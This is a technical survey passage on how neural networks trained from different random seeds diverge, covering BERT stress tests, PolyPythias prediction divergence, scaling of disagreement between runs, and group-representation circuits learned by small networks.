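They also pretrained BERT-large, a language model with 340 million weights, five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. To detect stereotypes, they compared how similar the model rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking". They repeated this for many professions and correlated the gap between the two ratings with the share of women in each profession. This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across runs, although the runs matched human similarity ratings about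 equally well (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90). On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy was between 96.0% and 96.5%, while the correlation with gender statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

Across runs, task performance was only weakly correlated with reliance on gender, with rank correlations of 0.21 for sentence similarity and 0.08 for pronouns. A developer could therefore choose a less stereotyped run with little or no loss of accuracy, but would need a separate test to find it.

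### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

McCoy and colleagues kept the pretrained BERT fixed and expected even more variation if the pretraining were repeated. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) made it possible to test this in *The MultiBERTs*. They pretrained the smaller BERT-Base 25 times with different starting weights and data orders, fine-tuned each copy five times per task, and released the pretrained models. Two fine-tuned models from the same pretraining run differ only in their fine-tuning seed, so their disagreement is a baseline for pairs from different pretraining runs.

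On MNLI, pairs of models with the same pretraining seed agreed on 93.6% of examples, and pairs with different pretraining seeds agreed on 90.1%. On the HANS examples where the heuristics fail, they agreed on 88.3% and 81.9%, respectively. As expected, changing the pretraining seed added more disagreement on unfamiliar inputs (6.4 percentage points) than on familiar ones (3.5). Most of the total disagreement was already present when only the fine-tuning seed changed.

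The relative influence of pretraining and later training can differ for other behaviours. Sellam and colleagues measured gender bias in a pronoun task, again as a correlation with employment statistics. They kept each pretrained BERT frozen and trained five small classifiers on top of it. Accuracy was stable at about 62.6%, but the bias ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. The average bias for each pretraining seed, taken over its five classifiers, had a standard deviation of 0.11. Averages over random groups of five classifiers, drawn regardless of pretraining seed, had a standard deviation of only 0.05. Chance in the classifier training thus explains about a fifth of the variance between pretraining seeds, and pretraining explains most of the rest.

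Differences between training runs can mislead experiments that try to change a model. Sellam and colleagues continued training each of their BERT models on text with the gendered pronouns swapped at random, which lowered the average bias from 0.42 to 0.26. Bias ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across the models before the treatment and from 0.0 to 0.4 after it, so a researcher who compared one treated model with an unrelated untreated one could have concluded that the treatment increased bias. Comparing each model with its own earlier state avoids this error.

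### Training data that fit two rules

The rules that fit a natural text dataset are hard to list. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) used artificial data that fit exactly two rules, much like the two-cue example. Small transformers with a vocabulary of 72 words learned to turn statements into questions. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, while the hierarchical rule, the correct one in English, moves the main verb's auxiliary.

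For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", both rules move "does" and give the same question. They differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The training questions and the ordinary test contained only sentences on which the rules agree, and the out-of-distribution test contained only sentences on which they differ. A network that follows either rule scores 100% on the ordinary test, but on the out-of-distribution test it scores 100% if it follows the hierarchical rule and 0% if it follows the linear one.

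Qin and colleagues influenced the choice with a second task, in which the network repeated a statement. Some statements had a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "the unicorn that doesn't sing", which linguists call centre embedding. Others had the extra clause at the end. They trained each mixture of the two kinds with 50 seeds, and every run scored 100% on the ordinary test.

- With no centre-embedded statements, all 50 runs failed to learn the hierarchical rule.
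- With only centre-embedded statements, the runs strongly favoured the hierarchical rule.
- With a mixture, such as 10% of statements with the clause at the end, the runs split. Some settled at 100% on the out-of-distribution test, some settled at 0%, and others kept swinging between high and low accuracy during training.

Only the runs that settled divide cleanly into two groups. A second task, changing verbs from past to present tense, gave similar results. In that task, the share of centre-embedded sentences determined whether most runs learned to match a verb with its subject or with the nearest noun.

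In another series of experiments, Qin and colleagues used only centre-embedded copied statements and varied the number of distinct sentence structures among them. With fewer than five structures, the networks handled only structures they had already seen. With five to 20, training was unstable and the outcome depended on the seed. With 50 or more, the runs reliably settled on the hierarchical rule. But when 99% of the statements had the clause at the end, greater variety among the remaining 1% made the runs agree on the linear rule, which was the wrong one.

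These results qualify the argument that an extra task helps only if it includes inputs on which two solutions differ. Copying a statement never requires choosing between the two question rules, so both rules still fit the training tasks perfectly, but adding the copying task changed which one the network was likely to learn. Qin and colleagues propose that a network needs to keep track of several subjects and verbs at once to predict centre-embedded sentences, and that a hierarchical structure is an efficient way to do so. They caution that results from small artificial languages may not carry over to larger models or to training on many tasks.

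### How much of the variation is noise

A test set is a finite sample, so two equally good networks can get different scores by luck. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) argues that luck explains nearly all the variation in accuracy between ordinary runs. Jordan trained an image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points. To check whether some seeds were better than others, he split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 percentage points.

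Suppose a share εᵢ of the runs get image i wrong, and a run's error on one image tells us nothing about its errors on others. With n test images, the variance of the accuracy between runs is then

variance = (1/n²) × [ε₁(1 − ε₁) + … + εₙ(1 − εₙ)]

For CIFAR-10, this formula gives a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, and the measured value was 0.149. The small excess reflects real differences in quality between the networks. Jordan estimated that with an unlimited test set, accuracy would have a standard deviation of 0.033 points for CIFAR-10 and 0.034 for ImageNet.

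This is a strong objection to treating every gap in test accuracy as a difference in ability, and it makes picking the luckiest of many such runs pointless. The runs still differ, because each makes its own scattered set of mistakes, even though the totals are nearly equal. Jordan gives the example of two photographs that 36.2% and 60.7% of the runs label correctly. If the errors are independent, 21.97% of the runs should get both right, and 21.83% did. The disagreement between CIFAR-10 runs that Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured is therefore real, although the differences in accuracy are mostly luck.

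Jordan's formula also helps identify more systematic differences between runs. If two runs follow different rules, one rule gets a whole class of inputs wrong, so accuracy varies far more than it would if errors were independent. Since ε(1 − ε) is never more than 1/4, independent errors can produce a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n). On subject-object swaps, McCoy and colleagues' runs had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. Independent errors could produce that only if the test had eight sentence pairs or fewer, and an accuracy of 66.2% is impossible with so few. The split between 0% and 100% in Qin and colleagues' experiments is an even clearer case.

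The same check supports some of D'Amour and colleagues' results and weakens others. The corrupted ImageNet set has 50,000 images, so independent errors would give a standard deviation of at most 0.22 points. ResNet-50's standard deviation on pixelated images was 2.4 points, about ten times that. For ObjectNet, D'Amour and colleagues calculated that errors falling at random among the runs would rarely produce as much spread as they saw (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50), but could easily produce the spread on ordinary ImageNet (p = 0.203). In the retina study, the extra variation on the new camera was also larger than the smaller sample would explain (p = 0.007), though there were only ten runs.

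D'Amour and colleagues' evidence on skin conditions is weaker. Ten runs of a network that diagnoses skin conditions from photographs appeared to vary more within some skin types than overall. Sampling noise could explain this in three of the four types they tested. The fourth gave p = 0.03, but four independent tests would produce at least one result that low by chance about 11% of the time. They call these results exploratory.

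Jordan himself found real variation when the test images came from a different source. He trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet and tested them on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same classes. The estimated standard deviation of the underlying accuracy rose from 0.034 points on ImageNet to 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch. With that much variation, 50 runs would typically include two that differ by more than a point. The estimate for ImageNet-V2, a new sample meant to match the original, was only 0.071. Jordan has no explanation for why real variation appears when the source changes, but the pattern fits underspecification.

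Noise alone can mislead researchers who compare recipes. Christodoulou and colleagues estimated that 86% of medical-imaging papers on classification and 53% of those on segmentation (outlining structures in an image) had more than a 5% probability of a false claim that a new method beats an old one. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds the variation between seeds to their calculation, so such claims need more evidence.

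### Larger and newer models

Most of the language experiments above used versions of BERT, which are tiny by current standards. If capability removed idiosyncrasies, larger models should vary less between runs. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an improved successor to BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 language tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy averaged 85.05% with a standard deviation of only 0.24 points, but two runs still gave different answers to 5.2% of the questions.

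The spread was much larger on some other tasks, but for a different reason. On one version of RTE, a small inference task, accuracy averaged 69.6% with a standard deviation of 18.2 points. Three runs at 84% and two at 48% would give almost the same figures, so some runs probably failed to learn the task at all. Runs that differ this much in accuracy are not equally capable, so comparing them reveals little about hidden differences between good runs.

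Jordan's results show a similar effect of unstable training. He fine-tuned BERT-Base and BERT-Large 1,000 times each on a paraphrase task. The estimated standard deviation of the underlying accuracy across runs was 0.21 points for BERT-Base and 2.08 for BERT-Large. Other researchers have suggested that longer training with smaller steps makes BERT-Large more stable, so the larger spread may come more from the training settings than from the model's size.

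In vision, greater capability had no consistent effect on how much runs differed. D'Amour and colleagues' BiT runs were more accurate than their ResNet-50 runs on every test. The BiT runs varied less on pixelated images (0.8 points against 2.4) but more on images with altered contrast (1.9 against 0.8). The ResNet-50 runs started from scratch, while the BiT runs shared one pretrained network, which should make them more alike.

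For language models, Zhou and colleagues tested only on data from the same source as the training examples, so their results cannot establish whether the out-of-distribution spread is smaller for RoBERTa-large than for BERT, let alone for the much larger models now in use. Experiments that repeat pretraining at several model sizes address that question more directly.

### Causes, tests and costs

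Because runs of one recipe differ only in the seed, these experiments can show that the seed caused a difference, but not how. McCoy and colleagues changed the classifier's starting weights and the data order together, so their results cannot separate the two effects. It may not matter much which one changes. Summers and Dinneen found that changing a single bit of a network's starting weights led to as much disagreement between runs as changing the whole seed. Jordan confirmed this, although the result depended on the length of training. Training can amplify almost any small difference, and the seed is a convenient way to introduce one.

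The results also depend on the choice of test. HANS revealed differences between runs because its designers had guessed which shortcuts a network might learn, but only a few of its constructions separated the runs widely. Among the 100 BERT-large models that D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned on MNLI, accuracies on different stress tests were mostly weakly correlated. Two runs that match on every existing test may still differ on a new one.

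The computation required limits retraining experiments on larger models. Each of the 25 MultiBERTs took about four and a half days to train on 16 of Google's specialised chips, and pretraining a frontier model takes far more computation. Developers also normally release only one finished version of a frontier model, so outsiders cannot tell which of its behaviours would have differed with another seed. Changing only the seed also understates the range of possible outcomes. D'Amour and colleagues point out that developers make many other somewhat arbitrary choices, such as batch size and learning rate, and expect that varying these as well would produce a much larger set of networks with the same test score.

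## Language models pretrained several times at several sizes

The most direct way to test whether size removes seed effects is to pretrain language models of several sizes, several times each, with the same recipe. Runs of the same size differ only in their seed, so researchers can check whether large models disagree less than small ones. Sellam and colleagues' MultiBERTs are all one size, so they can't be used to look for a trend. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides models of several sizes, each pretrained several times.

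### Fifty runs of one recipe

The set extends Pythia, a family of openly released language models. It has ten runs at each of five sizes: 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights. Each run trained for 143,000 steps on the Pile, a collection of English documents with about 300 billion tokens. The seed determined both the starting weights and how the documents were shuffled into batches. Van der Wal and colleagues saved 154 checkpoints (copies of the weights) per run so that others can study how the models change during training.

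On multiple-choice tests, runs of the same size had similar scores, and larger models did better except on tests where every size was close to guessing. The runs agreed much less on individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It settled near 0.5 by about step 10,000. If chance agreement is 25%, a κ of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. After step 10,000, each run continued to move toward its own final answers, but agreement between runs did not increase.

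Two of the 50 runs were outliers, both with 410 million weights (seeds 3 and 4). Their loss jumped during training and their accuracy dropped. Statistics of their weights, such as overall size and spread, departed from the normal pattern long before the scores fell. Their failure doesn't count as an idiosyncrasy because these two runs are less capable than the others, but it shows that a training recipe that works for eight seeds can fail for two more.

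### Comparing whole predictions

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next, and a comparison of chosen answers ignores most of that information. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full predictions of five PolyPythias runs at each size. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two predictions p and q, it is

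KL(p‖q) = sum over all tokens of p(token) × log [ p(token) / q(token) ]

Suppose there are only two possible words, "mat" and "sofa". After "The cat sat on the", run A gives "mat" a probability of 80% and run B gives it 50%. Then, with natural logarithms,

KL(A‖B) = 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19

This is the extra loss that run B would have, compared with run A itself, on words drawn from A's prediction. It is zero only if the two predictions are identical. The order matters slightly, since KL(B‖A) is about 0.22. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged the divergence over pairs of runs and over 4,662 tokens of text from the Pile that the models had not trained on. They found four phases:

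- Uniform phase (to about step 16): the networks have learned almost nothing and give nearly equal probability to every token, so their predictions are similar.
- Sharp convergence (steps 16 to 256): every run learns how common each token is and predicts from those frequencies, whatever the preceding text. The runs quickly become more alike.
- Sharp divergence (steps 256 to 2,000): the runs begin to use the preceding text, each in its own way, and their predictions move apart.
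- Slow reconvergence (from step 2,000): the runs gradually become more alike again, at a rate that depends on their size.

The first three phases occupy less than 2% of training. The last phase begins at about the time the models form induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that induction heads help to stabilise predictions.

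Every model's loss fell throughout, even while the runs were diverging. This is possible because runs can learn the same things in different orders. Suppose that "The cat sat on the" is always followed by "mat", that "The guests sat on the" is always followed by "sofa", and that the two phrases are equally common. Two runs that have learned only the word frequencies give each word a probability of 50% after either phrase. Their loss is 0.69 and their divergence is zero. Run A then learns the cat phrase and raises "mat" to 90% there, while run B learns the guests phrase and raises "sofa" to 90% there. Each run's loss has fallen to 0.40, but the divergence between them has risen to 0.44. When each run also learns the other phrase equally well, the loss falls to 0.11 and the divergence returns to zero.

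Among the real models, larger ones reconverged faster. The smallest hardly reconverged at all and ended training about as far apart as they began. They did not start very far apart, because untrained networks all make nearly uniform predictions. By the end, the small models had learned a great deal but had not reached a common set of predictions.

Agreement between runs also differed greatly by kind of word, which the average does not show. Runs came to agree on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". They stayed further apart on content words, and on rare tokens they ended further apart than before training. Even in models with 410 million weights, predictions for nouns were no more alike at the end of training than at the start. Function words are also frequent, but a regression that included both frequency and part of speech supported the same conclusions.

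The experiment's main limitation as evidence about size is that its largest models have 410 million weights, which is very small for a language model. The test text is also short and comes from the same collection as the training data, so the main measure does not cover out-of-distribution inputs. Fehlauer and colleagues found broadly similar phases on BLiMP, a test that pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones, but BLiMP does not set two learned rules against each other as HANS does. Their five seeds include seed 3, one of the outliers at 410 million weights. It is in four of the ten pairs at that size, which, if anything, probably makes the largest models look less alike than ordinary runs would.

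### Runs with billions of weights

In November 2026, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo published a much larger comparison, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. They measured disagreement in Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi, three model families with several seeds per size. The largest Delphi models have 9.7 billion weights. The test text came from web pages collected in August 2026, after the models were trained.

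Ravanbakhsh and colleagues combined the runs of each size into a pooled prediction by averaging their log-probabilities. They measured disagreement as the average KL divergence from the pooled prediction to the individual runs, which equals how much pooling lowers the loss. They then compared disagreement with the reducible loss, the part of a model's loss that a perfect predictor would avoid. The table shows how both figures change from the smallest to the largest model in each family. DataDecide has two rows because the seed comparisons cover two of its training text collections, C4 and Dolma.

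| Family | Weights | Seeds per size | Disagreement (nats per byte) | Disagreement as share of reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million to 405 million | 6–10 | 0.047 → 0.030 | 8.1% → 11.7% |
| DataDecide, C4 | 7 million to 1.3 billion | 3 | 0.038 → 0.021 | 5.3% → 11.8% |
| DataDecide, Dolma | 191 million to 1.3 billion | 3 | 0.027 → 0.020 | 9.5% → 11.6% |
| Delphi | 447 million to 9.7 billion | 3 | 0.031 → 0.016 | 9.3% → 14.4% |

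Larger models disagree less, but the decline is slow. In each family it roughly follows a power law,

disagreement ∝ N^−γ

where N is the number of weights and γ is between 0.14 and 0.20. At those rates, halving the disagreement takes a model between 32 and about 150 times as large. This is slower than the wide-network argument would suggest, since variance proportional to 1/width would give a γ of about 0.33 in models whose depth grows in step with their width.

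Between the smallest and largest Delphi models, reducible loss fell by 66% and disagreement between runs fell by 48%. Runs of a larger model are therefore more alike in absolute terms, but a larger share of each run's remaining error is specific to that run.

The shares in the last column depend on an estimate of how unpredictable text is, because nobody knows the loss of a perfect predictor. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that the share rose with size across the estimates they considered plausible, though under some the rise could be small. The disagreement figures don't depend on this estimate. In Delphi, training data also grew with model size, from 1.2 to 160 billion tokens, so the decline in disagreement reflects both larger models and more data. The Pythia models all trained on the same amount of data, but Ravanbakhsh and colleagues left out Pythia runs with unusually high loss, which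 made the decline in that family somewhat shallower.

Disagreement fell more slowly on tokens that were hard to predict, much as Fehlauer and colleagues found that runs continued to differ on rare words. It was also higher on specialised text (chess games, chemical formulas, folk tunes in letter notation and computer-checked mathematics), but it still declined with model size. These texts are the closest the study comes to an out-of-distribution test, although the training data may have included some similar material. They can be used to measure how uncertain the runs are on unfamiliar text, but not to tell whether two runs have learned different rules.

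Large models trained from several seeds also differ in their benchmark scores, by amounts that vary with the test. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight runs of a model with 1.3 billion weights. Accuracy on several benchmarks varied greatly between runs, even when only the starting weights changed, while a measure of average prediction quality was relatively stable. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a model with 3 billion weights had average scores between 54.0% and 54.5% on a set of tasks, but their BLiMP scores spanned 1.6 points. Three runs are too few to estimate a spread precisely. These models are all far smaller than frontier models, and they are base models, without the further training that turns a language model into an assistant.

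### When the differences arise

Starting weights and data order seem to affect the final loss about equally. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compared five runs of a 300-million-weight model under each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied and 0.0072 when only the order varied. Varying either one alone produced most of the variation seen when both varied, which is similar to what Summers and Dinneen found when they changed a single bit.

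Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied the timing by letting small models share the first part of their training. Copies of one partly trained model then saw the remaining text in different orders. If the copies share a fraction s of the training, the fraction of the usual disagreement that disappears is approximately

0.857 × s^0.445

Sharing the first 0.5% of training removes about 8% of the disagreement between runs, and sharing the first 50% removes about 63%. Early training therefore has a disproportionate influence, but runs that separate at the midpoint still develop more than a third of the disagreement found between fully independent runs. According to *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026), the random starting weights bias a model toward certain tokens, and this bias remains detectable throughout training.

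### Abilities that only some runs acquire

An average over many tokens can change smoothly while a particular ability appears in some runs and not in others. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models with one layer failed on the longer numbers at every width, even with perfect accuracy at the training lengths. At three layers, some runs succeeded and others failed, with few in between. The share of successful runs then rose gradually with size.

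Variation between seeds may explain some "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly at a certain model size. Researchers usually train one model per size. Even if the chance of success rises smoothly from 10% to 90% as models grow, a series of single runs can jump from failure to success, and the jump can come at a different size for another seed. Zhao and colleagues still found two separate groups of runs when they repeated the analysis with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the correct answer. This addresses the common objection that sudden jumps are an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring, in which one wrong digit makes the whole sum wrong.

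To look for the same effect in larger models, the researchers took Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models, and replaced the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer with random ones. They then continued training with 80 seeds on a mixture of 90% news text and 10% questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The models with 0.5 billion weights split into a group that answered almost no questions correctly and a group that scored at or above 25%, the level of random guessing. All of the models with 1.5 billion weights scored about 25% or higher. This is weaker evidence than full retraining would provide, because the split was mostly in whether models could answer in the required format and the runs shared most of their pretrained weights. The training losses of the 80 seeds formed a single smooth cluster.

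*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found a similar effect in the fully retrained PolyPythias. Abilities appeared abruptly and at random during training, when a run learned the attention patterns that the task required.

In these examples, larger models succeeded more often. Zhao and colleagues, however, found that larger models applied rules more consistently but differed more from one another on Qin and colleagues' question-formation task, where the training questions fit both a hierarchical and a linear rule. When 90% of the auxiliary sentences favoured the hierarchical rule, most three-layer models scored around 70% on the out-of-distribution test, which means that they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the linear rule.

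## Group-operation networks: one family of circuits, different choices

Zhao and colleagues had to infer which rule a run had learned from its answers alone, because nobody fully understands how those models compute them. Small algorithmic tasks allow a closer comparison. Adding numbers on a clock, for example, has so few possible inputs that researchers can test them all, and mathematicians have a complete list of the building blocks for one natural kind of solution. Researchers can search each network's weights for those building blocks and check whether two networks contain the same circuit. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, calls algebra "a cleaner laboratory" than language, where a behaviour such as refusing a request has no single correct form.

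Chughtai and colleagues based their case for weak universality on small networks that combine two elements of a group, a mathematical structure whose examples include clock arithmetic and card shuffles.

### Clocks and shuffles

A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into another element of the set. The rule must satisfy three conditions:

- Bracketing makes no difference: (ab)c is the same as a(bc).
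- One element, the identity, leaves every element unchanged when combined with it.
- Every element a has an inverse, written a⁻¹, which undoes it.

The hours of a twelve-hour clock form a group under addition modulo 12. Eight hours after 7 o'clock it is 3 o'clock, so 7 + 8 = 3. The identity is 12, and the inverse of 7 is 5.

The 120 ways of shuffling five objects form another group. Here ab means the single shuffle with the same effect as doing b and then a. Unlike on a clock, the order matters. Starting from ABCDE, swapping the first two letters and then the second and third gives BCADE, while reversing the order of the swaps gives CABDE.

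The network receives a and b as arbitrary symbols, with nothing to indicate that they stand for shuffles, and has to pick ab from the 120 candidates. Chughtai and colleagues trained their main network on 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

### Turning elements into matrices

A group representation assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each element a, in such a way that multiplying the matrices mirrors combining the elements:

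ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab)

Despite the name, this is a different idea from a network's internal representation of an input.

On the clock, we can represent each hour n by a matrix that rotates by n × 30°. The matrix for a rotation by θ has rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ). The matrix for 7 rotates by 210° and the matrix for 8 by 240°. Together they rotate by 450°, which is a full turn plus 90°. This matches the rotation for 3, which is 7 + 8 on the clock. A rotation of 150° per hour works equally well, because 7 × 150° + 8 × 150° ends at the same angle as 3 × 150°. A representation's frequency is the number of 30° steps it rotates per hour, so these two have frequencies 1 and 5.

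The simplest informative representation of the shuffles is the sign representation, which assigns each shuffle a single number. Any shuffle can be made from a series of swaps. Its sign is +1 if the number of swaps is even and −1 if it is odd. Two odd shuffles in a row make an even one, just as −1 times −1 is +1.

A more detailed representation uses 5 × 5 matrices that rearrange a list of five numbers. It splits into two smaller representations. One acts on lists of five equal numbers, which stay the same under every shuffle. This is the trivial representation, which assigns 1 to every shuffle. The other acts on lists whose numbers add up to zero, which they still do after any shuffle. It needs only 4 × 4 matrices, because four of the numbers determine the fifth. This is the standard representation, and it is irreducible, meaning that it doesn't split any further.

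Every finite group has a finite number of irreducible representations, and all its other representations are combinations of these. The group of shuffles of five objects has seven: trivial (dimension 1), sign (1), standard (4), standard times sign (4), two of dimension 5 and one of dimension 6. The squares of the dimensions add up to 120, the number of shuffles. The trivial representation carries no information about the shuffle, so a network could use the other six.

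The character of an element is the trace of its matrix, the sum of the entries on the diagonal. For a rotation by θ, it is 2 cos θ, which is largest when θ is zero. For the standard representation, it is the number of objects the shuffle leaves in place, minus one. The identity therefore has character 4, a single swap has 2, and a shuffle that moves every object has −1. In any representation, no element has a larger character than the identity.

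### The proposed algorithm

Chughtai and colleagues used these facts to propose a method for any finite group:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. For each candidate c, multiply the result by ρ(c⁻¹) and take the trace as the candidate's score.

In symbols,

score(c) = trace[ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)] = trace[ρ(abc⁻¹)]

If c is the right answer, then c = ab, so abc⁻¹ is the identity and the score is as large as possible. No other answer reaches this maximum if the representation is faithful, meaning that it assigns a different matrix to every element.

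With the standard representation, the score is the number of objects that c and ab send to the same place, minus one. The right answer scores 4, and the closest wrong candidates, which agree with ab on three objects, score 2.

A network can add the scores from several representations. Under the standard representation, the highest-scoring wrong candidates differ from ab by one swap, so they have the opposite sign. Adding the sign score raises the right answer from 4 to 5 and lowers these candidates from 2 to 1. The best wrong candidates are now those that agree with ab on two objects. They score 2, so the right answer's lead grows from 2 to 3. The sign representation could not identify the right answer by itself, because 60 of the 120 candidates would tie for first place.

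Each irreducible representation gives a separate circuit. The input weights store the lookup table, the neurons do the multiplication, and the output weights store the matrices for c⁻¹. A network could use any one faithful representation or a combination.

### Modular addition with numbers

On a clock, the character is a cosine wave, and the factor of 2 in front of it doesn't affect which candidate wins. To add 7 and 8 with frequency k, the algorithm scores each candidate c by

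cos(k × 30° × (7 + 8 − c))

The table shows the scores for three frequencies and their sum. The right answer is 3.

| Candidate | Frequency 1 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | 0 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 12 or 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 or 7 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 10 or 8 | −0.87 | 0 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

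Frequency 1 gives the right answer the highest score, but the neighbouring hours score almost as high. Frequency 5 also gives the right answer the highest score, with 8 and 10 next. A network that used only frequency 1 and another that used only frequency 5 would give the same answer to every sum on the clock. Frequency 3 can't separate 3 from 7 and 11, much as the sign can't separate half of the shuffles. All three waves peak together only at the right answer, so adding them increases its lead from 0.13 to 3.

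A larger lead means a lower loss, because the network converts the scores into probabilities. A network could also increase its lead by enlarging its weights, but training in these experiments penalized large weights.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) first identified this method in a trained network. The network was a one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 113 on 30% of the possible pairs, and it relied on frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With frequency 14 alone, the right answer would score 1 and its closest rivals, eight steps away on either side, would score 0.998. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no other answer scores more than 2.59, so its lead is more than 1,500 times as large.

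A weighted sum of the five waves accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Nanda and colleagues also used ablation, removing parts of the network's computation to see what depended on them. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. Chughtai and colleagues recognised the network's method as a special case of their algorithm, in which each frequency is one irreducible representation of the clock.

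### Evidence from 120 shuffles

The shuffle network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely has one hidden layer of 128 neurons. A combination of just two characters explained 84.8% of the variance in its output scores. The character of the sign representation explained about 26%, and that of the standard representation about 59%. These shares add up because the characters of different irreducible representations are uncorrelated.

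The weights were consistent with this. The input weights used only 17 of a possible 120 independent directions, one for the sign and 16 for the entries of the 4 × 4 standard matrices. The network used 119 neurons only for the standard representation and seven only for the sign, and two neurons never became active. The ablations tested how much the network depended on these parts.

| Change to the hidden layer | Test loss |
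|---|---|
| None | 0.0000024 |
| Remove the sign of ab | 0.0009 |
| Remove the standard matrix of ab | 7.55 |
| Substitute exact matrix entries for ab | 0.0000007 |

Without the standard matrix, the network did worse than guessing evenly among the 120 candidates, which gives a loss of log 120, or 4.79. Without the sign, the loss rose almost 400-fold but stayed very small. This is what the algorithm predicts, because the standard representation can find the right answer alone and the sign only increases that answer's lead over the others.

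For the sign, Chughtai and colleagues could follow the multiplication neuron by neuron. Each neuron outputs max(0, z), where z is its input. Let s and t be the signs of a and b. Some neurons are active only when the signs agree, and others only when they differ. The output layer adds the first kind and subtracts the second, which in simplified form gives

max(0, s + t) + max(0, −s − t) − max(0, s − t) − max(0, t − s) = 2st

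This is the product of the signs, apart from a factor of 2. Chughtai and colleagues expected the network to multiply larger matrices in a similar way but did not trace this in the same detail. The matrix for ab accounted for only 11.3% of the variance in the standard neurons, while the separate matrices for a and b accounted for more than three quarters. Removing the other components did not affect the loss.

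The ablations are strong evidence that the network needs the information in the matrix for ab, but weaker evidence that it obtains this information by multiplying two matrices. The algorithm is Chughtai and colleagues' interpretation of the network, and other researchers later contested it.

The 84.8% figure is also the highest from four runs. In the other three, which used the same design and the same shuffles, the characters explained 39%, 59% and 60% of the variance in the output scores. Chughtai and colleagues attribute the remainder to neurons that multiply imperfectly and leave unwanted terms behind. On clocks, where the matrices are simple rotations, the characters explained between 93% and 98% of the variance in networks of the same design.

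### The same recipe with different seeds

To test universality, Chughtai and colleagues used seven groups: addition modulo 113 and modulo 118, the rotations and reflections of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, all permutations of five and of six objects, and the 60 even permutations of five objects. For each group, they trained the one-hidden-layer network and a one-layer transformer on four seeds each, for 56 networks in all.

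All of the networks fit the proposed family of circuits. For every group and architecture, the representations used by a network explained at least 93% of the variance in its input and output weights, on average over seeds. Removing these representations' matrices for the product ab raised the average loss to about 6 or more.

The representations varied between runs. The table lists each run's representations in the order it learned them. The labels 5a and 5b stand for the two representations of dimension 5.

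| Run | Five objects, one hidden layer | Five objects, transformer | Clock with 113 hours, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sign, standard times sign, standard, 5a | sign, standard times sign | frequencies 16, 30, 56 |
| 2 | sign, standard | sign, standard times sign | frequencies 43, 53, 52, 49 |
| 3 | sign, standard, 5b | sign, standard | frequencies 25, 56, 33, 19 |
| 4 | sign, standard | sign, standard | frequencies 11, 12, 18 |

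The eight shuffle networks in the table almost certainly give identical answers, even though their internal computations differ. When a network answers wrongly, it has given the right candidate a probability of at most one half, so its loss on that pair is at least log 2, or about 0.69. The highest average test loss among the eight was 0.000031. Even summed over all 14,400 pairs, that is only 0.45, less than the loss from one wrong answer, so none of the networks can have made a mistake on the test pairs.

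In the BERT experiments, testing on a new kind of sentence revealed the differences between runs. No such test is possible here, because the group's operation table is finite and leaves no new kind of input to try.

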